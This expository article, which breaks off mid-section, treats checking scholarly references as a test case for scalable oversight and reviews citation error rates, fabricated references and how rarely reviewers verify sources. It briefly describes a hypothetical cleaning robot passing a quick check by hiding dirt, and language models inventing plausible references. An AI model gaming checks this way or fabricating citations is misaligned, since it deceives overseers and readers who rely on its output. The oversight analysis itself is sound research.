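# Verifying references at scale as a test of scalable oversight

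## What a reference check involves and why it bears on AI oversight

A reference is the entry in a scholarly text that names the earlier work behind a statement, with enough detail (authors, title, year, journal, often an identifier) for a reader to find it. Authors are responsible for getting references right, and journals rely on reviewers and editors to catch some of the mistakes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made checking references harder because they can easily produce one that looks right in every detail but names a work that doesn't exist. Checking references is also a small, well-documented case of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

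### Three questions about one reference

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a short letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They wrote that although hospitals used narcotic drugs widely, medical patients with no history of addiction seldom became addicted. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the letter as an example of how citation can distort a finding. By September 2026 Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 works citing the letter, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A reviewer who finds that claim in a manuscript, with the letter as its reference, can ask whether the letter exists, whether the reference gives its details correctly, and whether the letter supports the claim.

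An existence check needs a database or a web search. For the 1980 letter, one search by title finds the record and settles the question. A fabricated reference, meaning a reference to a work that does not exist, takes longer to settle because no single failed search shows that the work does not exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, describe checking chatbot-generated references by hand. They tried Google Scholar, then searched again by the full author list and by the full title. If they found nothing, they repeated the process in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, and finally paged through the relevant journal issue and searched the publisher's website. Even all these searches do not prove that a work does not exist. Roth (2026), in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent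 references*, quotes Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries, who can tell a patron only where a real article ought to appear and that she does not see it there.

Software does the same lookups in seconds. The toolkit *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) checks a conference paper's references in at most 35 seconds, and in about 15 on a laptop. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) ran an AI agent (a language model that can query databases on its own) over a doctoral thesis with 916 references. The agent also compared the details of the references, and finished in 90 minutes, or about six seconds a reference.

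Checking the details means comparing each field of the reference with the true record. Linardon and colleagues compared the author list, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and DOI (the digital object identifier that publishers attach to an article). A wrong detail in a reference to a real work is a bibliographic error. For example, a manuscript that dated the Porter and Jick letter to 1981 would contain a bibliographic error, but a reader could still find the letter.

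The comparison is mechanical, but deciding when a faulty reference counts as fabricated takes judgment. Linardon and colleagues accepted a work as real if both title and authors closely matched a publication. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, counts a reference as fabricated if a search finds nothing, or finds only a similar paper while at least two key details match no reliable source. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education, does not count an incomplete reference as fabricated if the details it does give are correct and the work is identifiable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, check the title alone. Any count of fabricated references therefore depends partly on the rule used. For example, a reference with a real title, invented authors and the wrong conference would pass the title test but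 count as fabricated under the rule in *HalluCitation Matters*.

The support check is a different kind of work, in which the reviewer has to get the cited text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it backs the claim. The Porter and Jick letter is so short that finding the passage takes no effort, but the reviewer still has to notice that the letter concerned patients in hospital, while the manuscript's claim covers opioids in general, including those that people take at home. A reviewer who checked only that the reference's details were correct would miss this. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) points out that the support check is also narrower than ordinary fact-checking, because it tests only whether the source that the author chose backs the claim, whatever the rest of the literature shows. A true statement can therefore fail the check if the cited source doesn't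 support it.

Fang and colleagues asked 203 researchers with reviewing experience what hinders such checks. The most common answer was lack of time (88%), followed by difficulty locating the exact statement in the source (63%), mental effort (47%), an unfamiliar field (43%) and lack of access to the cited paper (40%). Lack of access also limits automated checks. Mocan and colleagues built software that fetches cited papers and compares them with the claims, but it obtained the full text for only 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine, and more than half of the papers it could not get had no free copy online.

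Estimates of how long a person needs for a support check must come from studies of similar tasks. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, timed three annotators who judged whether news passages supported single claims. They took 31 seconds on average when they saw a whole cited passage and 9 seconds when they saw only the exact words at issue. These times exclude searching, since the interface showed them nothing else. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators who looked through up to ten web pages for each claim needed about three minutes per judgement. Three minutes is probably an underestimate for a scholarly reference, because scientific papers are longer than most web pages and the annotators already had the pages they needed to check.

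The average paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had more than 80 citations in 2024, according to Fang and colleagues. Even at three minutes each, checking 80 references would take four hours. In the experiment in *FactReview* (2026), graduate students working without AI help spent 95.6 minutes on an entire review, so checking support for every reference would more than triple the time a review takes. The software of Mocan and colleagues takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, most of it spent fetching papers.

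### Names for the errors

Fabricated references are also called hallucinated, ghost or phantom citations. Medical researchers, who have studied the accuracy of references longest, separate citation errors from quotation errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025) explain in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that a citation error is a technical slip, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number, while a quotation error occurs when the source does not support what the author cites it for, whether or not the words are quoted directly. Outside medicine, "citation error" can mean either kind, so "bibliographic error" is a safer name for the technical slip.

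Quotation errors are graded as major or minor. In a major error, the source gives the claim no support at all. Baethge and Jergas take an example from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues: a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error is an inaccuracy that leaves the main point standing, such as "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The opioid letter is hard to grade because the claim seriously misrepresents it, which suggests a major error, yet the letter does support a weaker claim about hospital patients. The grades measure only how far a claim departs from its source, not how much harm the error does.

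A secondary citation names a work that repeats a finding instead of the work that first reported it. For example, Fang and colleagues mention a 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues of how later works had used the 1980 letter. Citing Fang and colleagues for that analysis would be a secondary citation. Many medical studies count this as an error, partly because the reader does not find the claim in its original form and the wrong people get the credit.

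### Scalable oversight

Dario Amodei and colleagues set out the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its makers want an office that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the result of every training run, so the makers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check without cleaning the office properly, by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few careful inspections with many quick checks, and learning under what conditions the quick checks are reliable.

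In that example the overseer knows what a clean office is and lacks only the time to check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on skill, defining the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise concerns tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, lists both reasons why human checking fails: frequent evaluation costs too much, and some outputs are too hard to evaluate. Hiring more checkers helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

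Most of the later work concerns difficulty rather than volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both the 2016 and 2022 definitions and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The literature on reference checking comes close, although until recently it dealt with output from people.

Checking whether a cited work exists is much like checking the robot's room for visible dirt: it is quick but only loosely related to what matters. Checking whether the work supports the claim is like the inspection that takes hours. For a long time, it was good enough to see that a reference looked complete and plausible, which took even less effort. Such a reference was decent evidence of a real work because inventing one took trouble and brought little gain. Marcyk told Roth that before ChatGPT appeared in late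 2022, she could be fairly certain that any citation a patron sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get. Language models have since made plausible references easy to invent.

### What makes references a useful test

To test whether an oversight method works, someone has to know the right answers, and for many of the tasks that worry AI safety researchers nobody does. The right answers are easier to establish for references. Despite librarians' caution, a cited reference "exists or it does not", as Zhao and colleagues put it. Whether it supports the claim it is cited for is less clear-cut. Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is no gold standard and that personal judgement is always involved, but in their experience double-checking a quotation is often straightforward. Seven of the studies they reviewed reported how well raters agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73, where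 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reference checks also get harder in distinct steps. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose that journals check separately whether a reference exists, whether its details are correct, and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. They rate the scope for automation as high for the first two checks where the records are well structured, and as low to moderate for the third, where they want a human to decide. An observer can therefore watch the same staff at one institution handle an easy check and a hard one on the same reference.

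There is also a long human baseline. Baethge and Jergas drew on 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations that authors made between 1984 and 2022, almost entirely before chatbots could have written them. The overseers work under real conditions, with deadlines and other things to do, whereas experiments on oversight methods such as debate and critique mostly recruit people for the purpose. Zhao and colleagues call science arguably the best case for catching fabricated material, given its indexes, citation norms and layers of editorial review. If checking fails in science, it probably also fails where records are poorer, but success in science would be much weaker evidence that checking works there.

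The main doubt is that existence checks may be too easy to teach anything about hard oversight. They work because publishers and libraries built a nearly complete record of published work for other purposes, and a program can search it without understanding the paper. No comparable record lists which experimental designs are sound or which pieces of code are safe. Existence checks therefore help with the volume of AI output but not with its difficulty. Support checks are closer to the hard problem, especially for a reviewer outside her own field. One reviewer interviewed by Fang and colleagues thought that 90% of the citations in a field can't be checked without deep knowledge of it. But an expert who has the paper can usually settle the question in an afternoon, and that may not be true of work by AI systems that outperform every available expert.

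Studies of checkers, human or automated, often use the same few measures. The detection rate is the share of bad references that a checker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good references that it flags wrongly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all checked references that are bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are bad, and a checker has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 9 of the bad references and about 20 of the 990 good ones, so its precision is 9 in 29, or 31%. If 100 of the 1,000 references were bad, the same checker's precision would be 83%.

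None of these measures captures how authors respond once they know about a check. Suppose a batch of manuscripts contains 20 fabricated references and 80 quotation errors, and an existence check catches all 20 fabrications. If the authors replace them with real papers that they have not read and that do not support the claims, the batch still has 100 errors, none of which the existence check can detect. If the authors instead drop the 20 references and the claims that depended on them, 80 errors remain, but the share that the check cannot detect still rises from 80% to 100%. Both cases are examples of error displacement, in which detectable errors fall while the number or share of undetectable errors rises. Only the second case reduces the total number of errors in the literature, and someone has to do the slow check as well to tell the two apart.

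## How often references were wrong before language models

Medical researchers have checked references by hand since the 1980s. In 1985, De Lacey and colleagues took 300 references from medical journals and compared the cited works with the sentences that relied on them. Jergas and Baethge (2015) report in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* that 15% of the references had quotation errors. De Lacey's team judged 6.3% to be seriously misleading. Dozens of teams have since repeated the check in their own specialties, mostly on peer-reviewed papers. Their results are the best record of how accurately authors cited sources before chatbots could write citations.

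### The error rate in medicine

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 of these studies, which cover 32,074 quotations and 22 medical fields. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors, where the source gave the claim no support, affected 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors affected 7.8%. Secondary citations, which only 18 of the studies counted, made up 5.3%.

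Many of the major errors are clear-cut. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) describes a paper that cited an article by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of esophageal cancer. Lowe's article is about treatment and does not discuss causes. De Lacey gives an example of the same kind of error, in which the cited sources never mentioned Korsakoff's syndrome. One of Mogull's minor errors is a statement that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) had no association with later cancer, when the source had looked only at breast cancer. This is arguably worse than De Lacey's example of miscounted abscesses, but both count as minor.

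The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and it is fairly narrow because there are so many studies. Rates vary much more between individual studies, so Baethge and Jergas also give a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true rate of a new, comparable study would probably fall. It runs from 5% to 46%, which makes the pooled figure a poor guide to any one journal or specialty. They calculated the interval in log-odds, where the average of 16.9% becomes −1.59. The studies' true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.70 (a variance of 0.493). Going about two standard deviations in each direction gives log-odds of −3.02 and −0.16, or 5% and 46%.

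Some of the spread comes from differences in how strictly the raters judged. Kappa averaged 0.73 but ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across studies. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that reported agreement separately for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was just 0.26. The rate of major errors is therefore probably more reliable than the total. Error rates also seem to differ between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopedic journals that found error rates of 38% and 20%. Both studies sampled the American and British editions of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and found similar rates for each: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition, 15.8% and 16.2% for the British. Most of the gap must have come from the journals that only one study sampled.

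In 2015 Jergas and Baethge had put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. The fall to 16.9% in 2025 reflects a change of denominator, not more careful authors. The earlier rate was mostly errors per reference listed, while the later one is errors per quotation in the text, and authors quote the average reference 1.56 times. An article with 50 references would therefore contain about 78 quotations, with 12.7 errors at the 2015 rate and 13.2 at the 2025 rate. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies with the new denominator, they got 17.0%.

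The new denominator may be too large for some studies. Twenty-two of the 46 gave only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations by multiplying by the average of 1.56 quotations per reference. This assumes that the raters checked every quotation of each reference, but not all of them did. Mogull notes that one team judged only the first mention of each reference, and four others did not explain how they chose. If a team judged one quotation per reference, the number of references was already the correct denominator, and multiplying it by 1.56 makes the error rate too low. The studies with estimated denominators had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. Baethge and Jergas take this gap as a sign that their approach is conservative. They are probably right, and the true average in medicine may be closer to one in five than one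 in six.

Mogull had already made a similar correction in 2017, using 15 studies of original research articles and leaving out secondary citations where the data allowed. Those studies found 804 errors, a rate of 24.1% when divided by the number of references and 14.5% when divided by the number of quotations (again partly estimated). Mogull classed 64.8% of the errors as major, or 9.4% of all quotations. This total error rate is lower than the one Baethge and Jergas found, but the rate of major errors is slightly higher.

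Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time. The log-odds of an error changed by only −0.002 a year, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. Over the 38 years from 1984 to 2022, an error rate of 17% would fall to about 6% at the lower end of that interval and rise to about 30% at the upper end, so the studies can't rule out a slow improvement. Baethge and Jergas add that their estimate may be among the last that AI has largely left unaffected.

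### Other fields

Studies outside medicine are fewer, and most are small. For *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (2020), Smith and Cumberledge checked 250 citations and found that a quarter did not substantiate the claim. According to Times Higher Education, they drew the citations evenly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Communications*, *Science Advances* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They and Benjamin Riley later found nearly the same rate, 24.27%, in five leading history journals. The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports that they considered this an underestimate, because some citation conventions in history make sources hard to check.

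One of the larger samples comes from psychology. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,347 claims and found that 9.5% completely mischaracterized the cited work and another 9.3% left out important nuance. *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) discusses an analysis by Marcus and colleagues of briefs that the American Psychological Association filed to inform judges about research. In those briefs, 7% of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers.

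Secondary citations account for many of the citation errors in ecology. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) describes a study of marine ecology that found a total error rate of 13.6%, with more than half of it from secondary citations. Another study, of ecology journals, put the rate of secondary citations at 8.8%. Polar researchers found them in 9.2% of citations from 2018 and 2019, but in only 2.6% of a sample that went back to 1980, which suggests that the practice may be growing in that field.

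Unlike all of these studies, Wakeling and colleagues' own study asked the cited authors themselves to judge the citations. They emailed 127,928 researchers, showing each one a real paragraph from an article published between 2018 and 2020 that cited the researcher's work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. About 6.5% said their work was unrelated to the statement, and 1.6% said their work contradicted it. The share of citations judged inappropriate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

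Only 2% of the researchers replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. Wakeling and colleagues think that spam filters stopped many of the invitations, which would distort the result less than researchers choosing not to reply. Cited authors know the source better than any outside rater, but they also care more about how others describe it. They were still fairly tolerant. Of the 24.2% who thought the citing article oversimplified their work, 43.7% called the citation appropriate.

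| Field | Source | Claims checked | Wrong in any way | No support at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Baethge and Jergas | 32,074 | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Medicine, research articles | Mogull | 5,535 (partly estimated) | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| General science | Smith and Cumberledge | 250 | 25% | – |
| Psychology | Cobb and colleagues | 3,347 | 18.8% | 9.5% |
| All fields, judged by cited authors | Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 | 16.6% | 8.1% |

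The totals differ by as much as ten percentage points, but the share of claims with no support stays between 8% and 10%. The categories in the last column don't match exactly, because the column combines major errors, complete mischaracterizations, and sources that were unrelated to the claim or contradicted it. Still, the pattern fits the evidence that researchers disagree about where a fair simplification becomes a minor error, but agree more about sources that don't support the claim at all.

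### Wrong details and missing works

Bibliographic errors were more common than quotation errors, though usually less serious. Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals* drew on 66 surveys of reference accuracy and found median rates of 38% for bibliographic errors and 20% for quotation errors. These rates can't be added together, because one reference can contain both kinds of error. Many bibliographic errors are trivial. *The Accuracy of Reference Lists in Five Experimental Psychology Journals*, which examined issues from 1999, reports wrong author details in 12% of references, most often in the initials.

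Other errors make a real work hard to find. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* gives the example of Robert Rosenthal's 1979 paper "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results", which a later editorial cited as "An introduction to the file drawer problem". A search for that exact title would have found no such paper by Rosenthal, so a check that relies on titles alone would have flagged some references to real works as fabricated even before language models existed.

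Nobody knows how many references named works that did not exist. Jergas and Baethge removed references from their count if the original researchers could not trace the source, so their error rates would exclude any references to nonexistent works. Surveys of bibliographic errors include untraceable references but count them as badly garbled. *Citation accuracy*, a summary of the evidence, reports that De Lacey's team found bibliographic errors in 24% of references and classed 8% as major because they prevented readers from identifying the source, which in some cases may never have existed.

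Mogull quotes F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". The best-known imaginary source is "The art of writing a scientific article", which authors have cited hundreds of times. It began as a sample reference in a publisher's formatting instructions. Every copy has the same title, so a checker who has caught one can easily catch the rest, whereas chatbots can fabricate a different reference each time.

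### How errors spread

If two papers cite the same article with the same wrong page number, one reference was probably copied from the other, or both from a third. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury used such repeated misprints to estimate how many authors read what they cite. They studied about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of them, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared in 78 citations.

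At least 151 of the 196 authors had therefore repeated someone else's misprint. If the other 45 had all taken the details from the paper itself, the share of non-copiers would be 45/196, or 23%. Some of the 45 probably copied too and introduced a new mistake, but the estimate doesn't depend on their having read the paper, as Simkin and Roychowdhury explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. Each misprint led on average to 151/45, or about 3.4, repetitions. Copiers usually can't tell a misprinted reference from a correct one, so a correct reference should also lead to about 3.4 copies. With 3.4 copies for every reference taken from the source, the share taken from the source would be 1/(1 + 3.4), again 23%.

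Copiers also add misprints of their own, which breaks some of the chains. With *N* for all citations, *T* for all misprints and *D* for distinct misprints, the corrected share of authors who went to the source is

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*),

which comes to 22%. The formula assumes that the proportion of misprints has settled down. Allowing for the fact that the first reference was correct and that misprints took time to build up lowers the estimate to 17%. Simkin and Roychowdhury then simulated the process for twelve famous physics papers in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005). The individual estimates ranged from 10% to 49%. Assuming that the share was the same for all twelve papers, they put it at 18%, and very probably below 34%. They conclude that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

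Critics objected that some misprints are easier to make than others, so several authors could make the same one independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a typical reference can be misprinted in more than fifty likely ways, and that one misprint would need a probability of about 0.4 to account for 78 of 196 by chance. Some repetitions came from authors who reused their own faulty reference, and correcting for these raised the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper from 23% to 29%. Another critic pointed out that the citation database introduced mistakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 apparent misprints in the original articles and found that 16 of the references were correct. Even with these corrections, there is little doubt that copying was common.

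It is much less certain that the copiers had also failed to read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot prove this rigorously and argue only that it is the simplest explanation. Their definition of a reader is generous in that it includes anyone who took the details from the paper or another trusted source. But it excludes a physicist who read the paper as a student and later pasted the reference from a colleague's list. Their method also works only for very famous papers, because others have too few misprints to analyze, and authors may be more willing to cite a famous result from memory. The 80% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often authors copied references to classic physics papers than of how often they cited work they had never read.

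Other evidence on copying is mixed. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss two earlier studies that traced errors from a single source. Hoerman and Nowicke found copying in six of seven papers, a very small sample. Broadus looked at 148 papers and estimated that 23% involved copying. Broadus assumed that authors who copied had all used one well-known book. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that many copied from other papers instead, which would make 23% too low.

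In *Literature practices*, Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019) surveyed 112 authors in psychology and education about one of their own recent articles. Of the 104 who answered the question, 80 said they had not read every source they cited in full, and about a third said they had cited secondary sources they had read only in part or not at all. The percentage is similar to Simkin and Roychowdhury's, but the result is much weaker because an author who skimmed one source out of sixty would be among the 80. An author who skims a source can also still cite it correctly if they read the relevant part.

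*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) suggests that careful authors may also get a source wrong because they confuse it with another, remember only the gist, or have seen a claim so often that they believe it. The accompanying review of more than 1,400 papers found some support for this explanation and a miscitation rate of 44.8%, far above the averages in the table.

Small distortions can build up as later authors repeat them. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) uses software to compare the wording of citing sentences with claims in the cited papers, across 13 million sentence pairs. It describes a "telephone effect", in a passage quoted in Science Surf's *Citation quality*. If one paper reports a source loosely, later papers that cite both tend to report the source even more loosely. Science Surf notes that the study did not identify which citations were clearly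 wrong, so it measures how far citations drift from their sources, not how often they are wrong.

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* illustrates such drift with two citations of the 1980 letter by Porter and Jick, one from 1986 and one from 1999. The less faithful citation overstates the finding because it doesn't properly specify which patients the letter described. A later author who relies on the citing paper can't tell that the original claim was limited to hospital patients.

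### A criticism cited as an endorsement

The Newcastle–Ottawa scale is a checklist for scoring the quality of observational studies. In 2010 the epidemiologist Andreas Stang concluded in a commentary that the scale was unfit for use in systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. By December 2016 the commentary had 1,250 citations. *Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) examined a random sample of 100 citing papers. Of these, 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of those reviews cited the commentary as if it supported using the scale.

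Stang and colleagues conclude that most of these authors had not read the commentary. They suggest that authors found it when looking for a journal article to cite for the scale, because the scale's developers had described the scale only on a web page, never in a peer-reviewed paper. The commentary had no abstract, and the only hint of its verdict in the medical database PubMed was the phrase "critical evaluation" in its title. Some authors may have copied the reference from earlier reviews. A few of the papers that misrepresented the commentary were cited by many later papers that also cited it, but Stang and colleagues did not check whether those later papers repeated the mistake.

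The commentary is real, so checking only that it exists would not have caught the error in any of the 94 reviews. Checking whether it supports the claim would have required reading little more than its last paragraph, yet reviewers and editors repeatedly missed the error.

The case is extreme and shouldn't be taken as typical. Researchers tend to study how others cite a particular work because they have already noticed a problem with those citations, which is why Baethge and Jergas left such studies out of their average. In the single-source studies that Wakeling and colleagues review, error rates run from 7.8%, for a guideline on brain imaging, to the 98% that Stang and colleagues found. The opioid letter, too, is famous because others misused it.

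### Whether the errors changed any conclusions

An error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors did. Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence on this, and the most direct evidence they cite is an earlier study by Baethge of quotations to psychiatric articles. In that study, 21% of the wrong quotations were rated highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% intermediate and only 5% negligible. Those ratings suggest that most of the wrong quotations mattered to the citing papers' messages. But they describe the quotation's role in the text, and a paper's conclusion may still hold without an important quotation if its own data or other sources support it.

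Wakeling and colleagues asked cited authors why the citing article had used their work. Of the citations, 47% only gave background. The cited authors considered 68.9% of these appropriate, compared with 75.9% of citations for methods, data or tools. Errors were therefore somewhat more common in background citations, on which less depended, but the difference is too small to treat the errors as harmless.

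Of the 96 reviews that cited Stang's commentary, seven included only studies that scored above some threshold on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, so the scale helped decide what evidence they considered. A different scale, or none, might have led to different results, but nobody has redone the reviews to find out. The reviewers would probably have used the scale even if they had never come across the commentary. If so, the false reference hid a reason to doubt the method but didn't cause any mistakes in the results.

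Published corrections don't help much in counting the effects of wrong references either. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, 46.4% of authors had seen an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing about it. Only 11.3% had ever taken action, usually by writing to the citing article's authors, and 3.1% had contacted a journal editor.

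## How much reviewers check, and what a spot check can catch

In March 2020 the journal *Advances in Medical Education and Practice* published a survey by the physiologist Mohamed Iesa of 500 medical students at ten British schools. Two reviewers had approved it. Soon afterwards the journal learned that three articles cited in the background section seemed unrelated to the data Iesa attributed to them. One was about medical tourism. The data appeared to come from a fourth article, which the same journal had published two years earlier and Iesa had not cited. When the journal investigated, Iesa also could not provide satisfactory raw data for the survey, and the journal retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *‘An isolated incident’* takes its title from the publisher's reply. The publisher also said it saw no immediate need to change its policies. In the comments, Iesa defended the three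 citations, saying the articles were related to the survey's theme.

Reviewers often miss unsupported citations. The 8% of quotations that Baethge and Jergas found unsupported came mostly from peer-reviewed papers. But that figure doesn't measure how well reviewers catch such errors, because it leaves out the ones they caught. The rate in the submitted manuscripts could have been 9% or 16%. Most of the evidence on reviewers themselves comes from asking them what they do and from experiments that planted errors in manuscripts.

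### What reviewers say they do

The most direct evidence is a small survey, mostly of researchers in AI and computer security. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, posted a questionnaire on social media and emailed it to 300 researchers chosen at random from the program committees and author lists of leading conferences. They received 97 responses and discarded three for inconsistent answers. Of the 30 respondents who answered the questions for reviewers, seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and five said they do not check it, so 76.7% do not check references thoroughly.

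When Xu and colleagues asked reviewers who look at the references what they look for, 28 chose missing related work and only ten chose whether the cited papers exist. Two of the 30 said they frequently click on a DOI link to see whether a paper is real, thirteen said they do so occasionally, nine rarely and six never.

Even if the 30 reviewers were a random sample, the share of reviewers who check carefully could be anywhere from 12% to 41%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who care about references were more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. Xu and colleagues also warn that respondents may exaggerate their diligence. Among respondents who use AI tools, 86.7% said they always verify a reference that looks perfect, yet 41.5% of all respondents admitted they had pasted in a reference from the internet without checking it. Both biases would make reviewers look more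 careful than they are, so the true share is more likely to be below 23% than above it.

Of the 30 reviewers, 24 (80%) had never suspected that a submission contained fake references, but even perfectly alert reviewers could have given much the same answer. Xu and colleagues found untraceable or badly garbled references in only about 1% of the published papers they examined. If submissions had the same rate, a reviewer who had handled 20 of them would have had less than a one in five chance of seeing even one with such references, though the rate in submissions may well be higher.

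Older evidence is anecdotal but similar. In 2008 a journal told its reviewers that links to the database Web of Science would save them time in "ascertaining the accuracy and validity of the references". Henry (2008), in *Ref checking*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, admitted never having tried to do this and assumed that proofreading would catch any mistakes. Most of the academics who replied check a few references at most. They look up the source of a surprising claim, one on which the whole argument depends, or one they already know. One commenter doubted that even fastidious journals had a process for checking every reference. Another asked how often plausible papers had fictitious references, and someone replied that outright invention was probably rare.

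Review reports also suggest that reviewers pay attention to what is missing from the reference list. *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review* found that reviewers asked for additional citations in 25.9% of 932 reports for a general medicine journal. Some requests were self-interested, since a third of the requested citations were to the reviewer's own work.

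Journals give reviewers little reason to do more. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* criticizes most journals for not telling reviewers what they expect, and in a survey described in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 56% of reviewers said guidance was lacking. Guidance that does mention references varies. *Common Mistakes*, a training page for new reviewers from the US Office of Research Integrity, lists references among the minor problems, alongside abstracts in the wrong format. *Reviewer-coerced citation*, a journal's policy statement, welcomes comments on whether the reference list is complete and accurate. *Improving the peer review of narrative literature reviews* goes further, asking expert reviewers to compare at least some statements with their sources and to tell the editor which sections they could not verify.

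### Errors planted in manuscripts

Experiments are better than surveys at showing what reviewers notice, because the experimenters know which errors are there. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. According to Times Higher Education, Richard Smith, then the BMJ's editor, later said that nobody had found more than five and that 20% had found none.

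Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the reviewers, objected to this reading of the result. She wrote that she had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, and stopped there. She was sure that many others had done the same. If so, the counts would measure how many errors reviewers chose to report, not how many they saw. Smith replied that she had no evidence for this and that the BMJ had run similar studies more than once.

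In a larger BMJ experiment, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. Houghton (2022) reports in *Keep calm and carry on* that they found roughly one of the five minor errors. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

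Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not, the opposite of what we would expect if Greenhalgh were right that reviewers stopped once they had seen enough to reject a paper. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned the biased randomization, the error that reviewers caught most often, compared with under 40% of the others. The others had not seen enough to reject the paper, so they had no such reason to stop, yet they still missed most of the errors. Stopping early probably lowers the counts somewhat, but it can't account for most of the misses.

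Neither BMJ experiment is known to have included a false reference. Schroter's team planted methodological errors, and Godlee's team planted errors of method, analysis and interpretation. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch bad references, and they probably overstate it. An expert can spot biased randomization by reading the manuscript, but a reference to a nonexistent paper, or to a real paper that says something else, looks just like a good one until the reviewer checks the source. Reviewers who don't already know the source are likely to catch fewer than three in ten bad references.

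### The arithmetic of a spot check

Suppose one of a manuscript's 40 references is bad, and a reviewer checks four at random without making mistakes. The reviewer has a 4 in 40, or 10%, chance of finding the bad one.

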